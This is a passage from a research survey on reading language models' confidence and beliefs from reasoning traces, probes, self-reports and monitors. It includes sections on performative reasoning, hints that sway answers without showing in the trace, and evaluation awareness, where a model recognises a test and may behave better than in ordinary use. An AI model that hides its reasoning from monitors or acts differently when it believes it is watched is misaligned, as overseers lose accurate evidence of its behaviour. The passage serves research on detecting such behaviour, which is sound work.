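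Afrin and Shihab tested such corrections on eight small judges and eight kinds of task, and found that how well they work also depends on where the labels come from. A two-parameter correction fitted on one task worsened the Brier score on another in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did so in 13% of cases when fitted on another task, and in 9% when fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new one. Those 16 labels also reduced average ECE from 0.393 to 0.254. A similar number of labels from RewardBench might have raised the probe's scores to the right level, since their main fault on that test seems to have been that they were too low overall.

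## Does the trace show a belief when the model forms it?

Even a well-calibrated estimate taken at the end of a trace doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. If a model chooses an answer in the first few lines and then writes two pages of apparent deliberation, a reader may infer doubt that the model never had. *Reasoning Theater*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire AI and Harvard University, calls such writing performative and measures how common it is.

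The researchers trained their probes to predict the model's own final answer, whether or not it was correct. This avoids the main problem with the probes on judge models, which is that those probes learned to predict correctness.

### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

The study covers the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. Both answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and from the harder GPQA Diamond. The researchers cut each trace at many points and predicted the final letter in three ways:

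1. An attention probe read the activations for all the tokens so far. It learned how much weight to give each token, combined the activations accordingly and gave a probability for each letter.
2. In forced answering, the researchers closed the model's reasoning, started its reply for it and read the probabilities of the four letters.
3. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the partial trace as text and named the letter the model seemed likely to choose.

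Probes had to combine tokens to predict R1's final answer well. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe predicted the final letter 88.0% of the time, while a linear probe that read one token was right 31.9% of the time, close to chance. Last-token probes can work for a judge's finished verdict, but most single tokens in the middle of a trace seem to carry little information about the answer.

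### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted R1's final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the monitor could. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

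The researchers summarised this contrast in a performativity rate. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace, took its slope in every 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences between slopes:

$$\text{performativity} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in accuracy per full length of the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%, the rate is $|0.10 - 0.65| = 0.55$. If both rise from 30% to 95%, the rate is 0.

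| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for R1. It is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, though that model's rate on GPQA Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU. The rate measures how fast the monitor catches up with the probe, so a monitor that stayed 50 points behind throughout would have a rate of 0. The rate is therefore only meaningful alongside the accuracies.

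The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and used them unchanged on GPQA Diamond, which could have made answers there look harder to decode. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same contrast between the two benchmarks.

How early the answer is available also depends on the model. Across four smaller models distilled from R1, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.4% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) to 73.4% for the largest (32 billion). For the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy was fairly flat for much of the trace and rose late. A smaller model may need to reason through a question that R1 can answer from memory. Some of these probes failed to train properly, so their low accuracy is weak evidence that the information was missing.

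### What the monitor was asked

The monitor's instructions account for some of its delay. It was told not to solve the question, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards one answer. It therefore reported which option the text had visibly committed to, rather than how probable each option was. A reader who was asked for the probability of each option might have given the eventual answer 60% well before the monitor named it.

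The probe and forced answering could also draw on what R1 knew about the question, whereas the monitor had to ignore its own knowledge.

None of the three methods measures credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.40 in option B and 0.20 in each of the other three. It will choose B every time, so a perfect predictor of its choice would give B a probability near 1 from the beginning. A reader who took that number for the model's credence would overestimate it by about 0.60. The "belief" in *Reasoning Theater* is better understood as the answer the model is likely to give.

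*The Cost of Reasoning* similarly interprets the rise in the probability of the answer's tokens during reasoning as commitment to the trace, not as reduced uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

### Does a decodable answer amount to a belief?

A probe can also succeed by detecting the option name a model is about to write. Just before that name, the model's activations must contain whatever it needs to write it, whether or not it favours the option. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training separate probes to predict the next option named and the final answer from the same token. They chose tokens just before the first mention of a wrong option, in traces that had not yet named the right one.

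On synthetic logic puzzles, the probes for Qwen3.5-4B predicted the next option the model named 96.6% of the time (baseline 23.4%), but its final answer only 22.1% of the time (baseline 18.6%). Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. In an exploratory test on Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers replaced the activations before one option's name with those from before another's. This made the model name the other option next in 70.0% of cases but changed its final answer in only 0.5%.

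The results reversed in a set-up closer to *Reasoning Theater*, where Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions and an attention probe took the whole trace so far as input. Probe accuracy was 62.8 percentage points above baseline for the final answer and 23.0 points above baseline for the next letter. Before the trace mentioned any letter, the probe for the final answer was already 40.2 points above its baseline. Han and colleagues changed the model, task, positions and probe together, so they could not tell which change caused the reversal.

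On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. Its predictions therefore reflected something about the model, not just the solutions to the questions. But they could still have reflected an early leaning that different reasoning would have changed.

Changing the activations can show whether such a leaning affects what the model does. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A linear probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between the two decisions and added it to the activations or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this reversed between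 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted, while a change of similar strength in an unrelated direction reversed none.

In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was one for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. After the intervention, it reasoned its way to a decision to set the volume to 100. A reader of that trace would see reasons for the decision but not what caused it. However, the researchers kept applying the intervention while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's state before reasoning was enough to determine the decision.

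### Do "wait" and "actually" mark a change of mind?

The text did reveal something about R1's confidence. *Reasoning Theater* used the monitor to mark three kinds of turning point in each trace: reconsiderations ("Hmm"), realisations ("Oh, I see now") and backtracking ("No, that's wrong"). It then separated out the MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. These made up 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS-120B's 514.

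| Turning points per step | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS-120B, always confident | GPT-OSS-120B, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but these figures differ only about twofold. For a reader who thinks a step from one of R1's traces is equally likely to come from either group, a turning point there is useful but far from conclusive evidence. It should raise the probability that the trace is one of the less confident ones from 50% to $0.045/(0.045 + 0.020)$, or about 69%.

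The timing of turning points was less informative. In one R1 trace, a realization about a difference between Python versions appeared at about the same place as a change in the probe's prediction. To check whether this was typical, the researchers looked for turning points within ten steps of a 20-point change in the probability of the leading answer. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change as otherwise, but on GPQA Diamond they were not. For GPT-OSS-120B, turning points tended to come before the changes. The results also depended heavily on the window size and the threshold.

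When a reasoning model backtracks, it often returns to the same answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. About 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. A reader who took each return to the question as a sign of a rival answer would greatly overestimate how many alternatives the model was considering.

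Cheng and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal. These ratings only weakly predicted whether the model would stop there, with a rank correlation of 0.15 overall and 0.22 within a trace. (The highest possible value was just under 0.6, because most proposals are not the last one.)

The researchers found a stronger link when they intervened on the activations. They identified the direction that separated high confidence ratings from low ones, then shifted the activations along it, starting at a proposal in the middle of the trace. Shifting towards high confidence removed about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, while shifting towards low confidence added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Something related to confidence therefore seems to affect how long a model keeps checking, even though its stated confidence is a poor guide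 to when it will stop.

### Steps written after the answer has formed

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared internal and written answers step by step for nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. It used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output layer to the activations of any layer to get a probability for each token. A step counted as internally committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and as committed in writing if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the trace so far.

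The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers applied five overlapping detectors to the mismatches, and 58.0% of the 168,302 detections were "confabulated steps", in which the answer's probability changed by less than 0.02. They interpret these steps as text the model wrote after settling on an answer.

These percentages are a doubtful measure of belief. Both measures track only the correct answer, so a model that was sure of a wrong answer would count as uncommitted. The written measure also counts the correct answer as reached if the model merely mentions it while listing options.

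The criterion for a confabulated step also doesn't require the answer's probability to be high. It seems to include steps where the trace has mentioned the correct answer but the model still gives it little probability, so 58.0% is not the share of mismatches in which the model had already decided. In a check of 314 traces, the probability averaged 0.85 during confabulated steps and the committed answer never changed, but the check covered only 1,704 of roughly 100,000 such steps.

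The researchers also tested whether the models needed this text. When they cut a trace at a confabulated step and made the model answer, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut it at a random step. This comparison is biased towards their interpretation, because they picked the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability. Accuracy was only 2.8 points higher than when they cut the trace one or two steps away from the confabulated step.

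In another test, they replaced the step with text from a different problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. So some of the text a model writes after settling on an answer seems to contribute very little.

The results of cutting the trace also varied by task. The advantage over nearby cuts was 8.0 points on short logic puzzles but disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, in line with the contrast between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*. ProsQA, a set of planning problems, fits this pattern less well. The models almost never solved these problems without a trace and solved more than 94% with one, yet the two measures agreed on only 4% to 37% of steps. Either the first steps determined the answer, or the logit lens detected something other than a decision, such as a name already in the question.

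### When a hint decides the answer

A trace can also hide why a model came to favour an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply presented as the model's own, or a tag marking the "correct choice". They called an answer motivated if the model switched to the hinted option and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. They excluded traces that mentioned an expert or tag hint.

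They then compared non-linear probes with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which was given the whole trace and told what the hint was. The probes distinguished motivated from aligned answers about as well as the monitor when they used activations from before any reasoning, and better when they used activations from the end. In a harder test, the pre-reasoning probes also had to recognise cases where the model would resist the hint, and their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might do better.

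A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it doesn't know the answer, so the early probes may have detected this ignorance rather than a decision. That would still be a sign of the model's confidence before reasoning, and it would come from comparing the model's own answers, not from an answer key.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also probed for the hint at different points in the trace. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU with the expert hint, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start and 95% at the end, but its accuracy was close to chance in the middle. The model can still attend to earlier tokens, so a failed probe on a middle token doesn't show that the hint is no longer available to it. This may also be why attention probes worked in *Reasoning Theater* when single-token probes failed.

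### Is there usable confidence before reasoning?

Podolak and Verma reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from experiments with forced reasoning budgets. Reasoning raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.56 to as much as 0.88. They took this as a sign that the model has no latent information about its uncertainty and must first explore the alternatives in writing. Yet the probes in *Reasoning Theater* could often predict R1's answer before it had written anything.

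A model can clearly favour one answer but estimate poorly how likely that answer is to be right, which explains much of the conflict. *Reasoning Theater* decoded which answer the model favoured, whereas Podolak and Verma tested whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

What the confidence is about can also change during reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning from confidence after answering, much as P(IK) differs from P(True). Podolak and Verma always asked for the confidence after the answer, but many answers changed. Accuracy rose from 41% to 63% within the first 500 tokens of reasoning, so the early and late confidences were partly about different answers.

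The questions and models also differed. Podolak and Verma removed the options from their MMLU questions and included competition mathematics and hard factual questions. For their distilled model, the probe in *Reasoning Theater* improved mainly late in the trace. But difficulty is not the whole explanation, because reasoning also improved stated confidence on simple factual questions, where accuracy did not rise with longer reasoning.

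The remaining disagreement is about whether a model has no confidence before it reasons, or has some but can't report it. Podolak and Verma tested only what the model could report. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes worked on factual questions, which suggests that some models have information about how likely they are to succeed before they start reasoning, even if they can't yet report it.

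Podolak and Verma's figures also suggest that the model could report a little of this information. On factual questions alone, its stated confidence without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.66, clearly better than chance.

Their reader model's success does not show whether the original model had any confidence before it wrote the trace. They argued that if there is no hidden confidence, the trace must contain all the information behind the stated number, and they took the reader's success as support. But a reader would do equally well if the model had some confidence from the start and the trace gradually revealed it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that writing out alternatives helps a model state its confidence accurately.

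## Does a model know more about its own confidence than an outsider can?

If a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own state that an observer lacks, someone who sees only its text may be unable to fully recover whatever confidence it had before writing. Without privileged access, an outside estimate loses little by ignoring what the model reports about itself.

A correct self-report does not establish privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter has just used on them, and correctly says they have a fever. Because anyone else could have read the thermometer, Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

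In one experiment, four models guessed whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models guessing from the same sentences. This is weak evidence about whether models know their own confidence, because the sampling program applies the temperature after the network has computed its logits, while the network itself computes whatever confidence it has.

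### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues worried that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than whether this particular model knows the answer. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

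In the first experiment, each model learned to predict P(IK) from its own record on TriviaQA. On the test questions, model A was right on 650 that model B got wrong, and B was right on 826 that A got wrong.

| Which model was right | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions it could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher values to whichever set was easier. But the differences were only about 0.06, and both averages were below 0.5 even on questions the model got right. A's P(IK) could also reflect what A's record shows about which topics A is good at, and an outsider with the same record could learn that too.

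In the second experiment, the researchers gave an outsider that record. They trained two P(IK) predictors on each model's results, one starting from A and the other from B. The table gives their AUROC.

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Starting from B helped to predict B, but starting from A did not help to predict A. One explanation is that B was a slightly better starting point for predicting either model, which hid an advantage that A had in predicting itself. Let $S_{XY}$ be the AUROC of a predictor that starts from model $X$ and predicts model $Y$. If general skill and self-knowledge simply add up, the average advantage of predicting oneself is

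$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})\bigr] \approx 0.013$$

A difference this small could also be noise from training. The two experiments therefore suggest that a small part of P(IK) is specific to the model, but that a different model with the same record can achieve most of its accuracy.

### How much is just the difficulty of the question?

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence from population difficulty, which is how hard a problem is for a reference group of models. A model can be confident in its answer to a problem that is hard for most models. But in practice, an outsider can infer much about a model's confidence from difficulty alone.

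*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested an outsider that was given only the question. For GPT-4's answers to 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, it used as the confidence score the probability that Llama 2 70B, a much less accurate model, gave to its own answer. Llama's probabilities did slightly better than GPT-4's stated confidence on the main measure, which averages GPT-4's accuracy over every possible cut-off for withholding low-confidence answers (82.1% against 80.5%, where random confidence would get 73.5%). The AUROC was about the same, at 0.66 for Llama's probabilities and 0.65 for GPT-4's stated confidence.

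This worked partly because the two models tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.39. GPT-4's stated confidence was also coarse, taking only eight values and equalling 0.9 for half of the questions. Using Llama's probabilities only to break ties between equal confidences raised AUROC to 0.69, almost as high as the best mixture of the two (0.70). GPT-4's stated confidence therefore contained information that Llama's probabilities did not. GPT-4 may also have made finer distinctions internally than it reported, so Llama's success is not evidence that GPT-4 lacked them.

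Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models for self-knowledge by asking each one whether it could answer a question. When one model said yes and another said no, the model that said yes was only slightly more likely to be the better one on that question. This relationship disappeared once Moran and Whiting controlled for the models' overall accuracy. On trivia, the models largely agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how easy a question had to be before they said yes.

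Mathematics looked like an exception only because reasoning models tended to solve the problem before saying whether they could, which Moran and Whiting do not count as self-knowledge. Their test can miss changes in confidence, since a model whose confidence rises from 60% to 90% may say yes both times. It also covers only what models report, and they may have information about themselves that they don't report.

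In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations at the end of the question from either that model or another one. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma knows an answer will usually be right about Llama too.

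The researchers therefore also scored the probes on only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions of this kind, probes using a model's own activations usually did better, with an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher on TriviaQA for the four models tested. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a model retrieving facts from its own memory. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any layer. This resembles the earlier finding that probes trained on trivia worked for other facts but not for school mathematics.

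This is probably the best evidence that models have some private information about whether they will be right, but they have very little of it. The published figures imply that probes on a model's own activations performed close to chance on the disputed TriviaQA questions, with an AUROC of about 0.49 to 0.57 averaged over layers.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the outsider. During training, the two models usually succeed on the same questions, so the outside probe learns to predict success when the outside model can answer correctly. On the disputed questions, this cue is always misleading, which may explain part of the gap. But the cue could mislead the probe only if the outside model's activations contained information about whether that model can answer correctly, so the conclusion that such private information exists still holds.

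### When the outsider has the model's record

An outsider who has a model's past results and its current answer can predict whether that answer is correct at least as well as the model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models on roughly 10,000 graded MMLU questions to predict either their own correctness or another model's. In some runs the predictor saw only the question, and in others it also saw the response. The table applies the formula above to their AUROC values, so a positive number means that models had an advantage in predicting their own correctness.

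| Pair of models | What the predictor saw | Average self-advantage in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, from Kadavath and colleagues | Question | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and response | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and response | −0.014 |

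When the predictor sees only the question, a model's advantage over an outsider in predicting its own correctness is positive for all four pairs, but so small that Xiao and colleagues reasonably conclude that models have little or no self-knowledge of this kind. The advantage disappears when the predictor also sees the response. Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B was right with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama. Qwen can check Llama's answers because it answers more of the questions correctly.

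That makes Qwen a better judge of correctness but, as in the Toyota example, not necessarily of Llama's credence.

The same holds without training. Five smaller models averaged an AUROC of 0.685 when judging their own answers and 0.694 when judging other models' answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, but it did worse on its own answers (0.794) than on any other model's (0.819 to 0.844). Models' tendency to trust their own answers may be part of the reason.

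Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness better when Xiao and colleagues trained it on the results of eight models, including itself, than when they trained it only on its own results (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835). Some of this gain may come from having more examples.

Zhang and colleagues use a model's record without any training. One step of their method, XConf, finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the share it got right. Another model's record usually worked almost as well, but it failed where the two models made different mistakes. This agrees with the results on disputed questions, where an outsider's knowledge of difficulty stops being useful.

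### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

The strongest case for privileged access comes from testing whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than whether they answer questions correctly. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. They fine-tuned each model on its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

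Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't help GPT-4o much, as its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

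One of their results is close to a test of confidence. If a model asked for an animal would write "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that its second character is "a". After training only on its most likely answers, Llama 70B predicted such probabilities with an average error of 8.7 points on one task, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o. Llama therefore seemed to have information that was not in its training examples about how its probability was spread over the alternatives. However, these are probabilities of writing a word, not credences in a claim.

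Models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The failure to predict being swayed matters more here than the successes, because how firmly a model holds an answer under pressure has more to do with its credence than the second character of its output does.

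Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally simulate the start of its own answer and then read off a property of that answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the model would then have privileged access without representing its own state. Someone who can run the model could get the same information by sampling its answers, but someone with only a finished trace could not.

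### Is the advantage just similarity?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. Any model should be better at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. A fairer test would use a near copy as the outsider, such as the same model trained from a different random initialization.

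"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open-weight models, including some that were near copies of each other, on grammar and word prediction. For each pair of sentences, it measured which one a model gave the higher probability and which one the model picked as more acceptable when prompted. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a near copy's, but they didn't. In the grammar test, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and comparing a model with itself didn't raise the correlation beyond what similarity between models explained.

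This test is valuable because it scores reports against the model's own probabilities rather than an answer key. But the researchers did not train the models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues found little such ability before training, so the two results are compatible. Training may teach a model to use information that it otherwise leaves out of its reports.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models predict themselves better because they share their own learned concepts, which does not require explicit awareness of how they work. If that is right, a closely related model would read a model's trace better than a stronger but unrelated one. It would share more of the original model's mistakes, making it worse at finding errors but better at estimating credence.

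Newer evidence on behaviour is still mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how each would behave if a prompt were different, and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that saw their own measured history predicted their behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model with the same history reached 0.28. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in leading models, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than outside models' explanations did, even when the outside models were stronger.

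Much of this conflict may come from differences in what the outsider could see. In both of the recent negative results, the outsider had the same record of behaviour as the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, outsiders saw only inputs and outputs, whereas a reasoning model could also draw on its own trace. Access to the trace can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate trace, had an advantage too. Binder and colleagues' outsider had the record of behaviour and still did worse than the model, although there was no trace for it to read.

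A reasoning trace can contain more information about whether a model will succeed than the model's own report does. Moran and Whiting trained a very simple classifier on surface features of the text in which models reasoned about whether they could answer. On three of the six benchmarks, it predicted success better than the typical model's own yes-or-no prediction. The classifier learned from graded answers, so it may have corrected the models' judgement instead of recovering it. But its input was text that any outsider with the trace could read.

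## Do the methods work for beliefs other than "my answer is right"?

A model working on a programming task may also have a view on whether the task is a test, or whether the company that set it will still exist next year. P(True), stated confidence and correctness probes all concern the model's answer to a question someone asked, so they need some adapting to measure beliefs like these.

A correctness probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, but nobody has comparable labels for whether a model believed it was being tested. Someone reading the trace may find no mention of being tested. One can adapt P(True) by putting the statement "This is a test" in the prompt and measuring the probability that the model answers "True", but the statement may suggest a possibility the model had not considered, and so change the credence being measured.

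### The belief that a conversation is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

The simplest method is to ask the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of chats and of longer tasks with tools, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Their score, P(eval), is the share of replies that classify the transcript as a test. On 746 transcripts, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. On an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, AUROCs reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for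 tasks with tools.

Both benchmarks use the transcript's true origin as the reference value. This has the same problem as answer keys, because a model that mistakes a convincing test for an ordinary request is marked wrong even if P(eval) matches its credence exactly.

P(eval) is also a share of votes on differently worded questions, which need not equal a credence. On transcripts from two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the conversation's motivation (0.00 to 0.05), but nearly always did when asked about the conversation's origin (above 0.89). Averaging the two scores would give a little under 0.5, which looks like doubt even though the model answered both questions firmly.

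Asking the question may also make a model more suspicious. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it is unaffected by a rise that is equal for every transcript. But if the question raised the model's credence from 0.2 to 0.6 each time, every estimate of the original credence would be 0.4 too high. A model could also hide its awareness, and the researchers note that nobody had tested whether models answer these questions honestly.

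Developers more often have a judge model search the traces for remarks about being tested. This method and asking the model afterwards can show opposite trends in awareness between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

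Probes don't require asking the model whether it is being evaluated or waiting for its output to mention this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts that told a model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction. They scored new prompts by how far the activations lay along this direction. In all six open-weight models, the score at the best layer distinguished MASK honesty benchmark prompts from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on MASK showed no awareness of being evaluated, and the rank correlation between the probe's score and the awareness visible in the output never exceeded 0.19.

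That correlation is weaker evidence of hidden awareness than it appears. If only a share $p$ of outputs show any awareness, even a probe that ranked all of them above all the others would reach a rank correlation of only about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The maximum is about 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where $p$ was 6.1%, and about 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where $p$ was 0.17%. The remarks were so rare that much of the mismatch was inevitable. The probe could also have separated the two sets of prompts by their style or subject. However, when the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations of four models, the outputs mentioned testing more, so the direction probably has some connection to the idea of being tested.

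### A model trained to mark its own suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that write the sign "§" in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation and the sign from the trace. The model then wrote the sign in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, but in only 0.1% when the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation.

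They then tested whether methods built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant, could predict it from activations just before the model started reasoning. Besides probes, they tried the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words, and an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method.

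| Method | WildChat (user conversations) | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

None of the methods worked on all four sets, and these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a good score there is weak evidence that a method works.

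The sign may be an imperfect label, though. It appeared more often on prompts where the original model had written that the question looked like a test item (a correlation of 0.42), and slightly less often where it had suspected someone of testing its behaviour (−0.09). A probe that detected the second kind of suspicion would do badly in this comparison even if it measured it well. The sign is also either present or absent, so a model that writes it at a credence of 0.6 looks the same as one that writes it at 0.99.

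### Is silence evidence of low credence?

A model can be certain that Paris is the capital of France and never mention it while doing long division. A claim's absence from the reasoning trace is evidence of low credence only to the extent that the model would have mentioned the claim if its credence had been high.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's credence that it is being tested is either high (0.8) or low (0.1), and a reader considers both equally likely before seeing the trace. The reader's best estimate of the credence is then 0.45. Suppose also that the model mentions testing in 1% of traces when its credence is low, and in a share $m$ of traces when it is high. After a trace that doesn't mention testing, Bayes' rule gives

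$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-m)}{0.5\,(1-m) + 0.5 \times 0.99}$$

| Invented mention rate when credence is high ($m$) | Probability of high credence after silence | Estimated credence after silence | Estimated credence after a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

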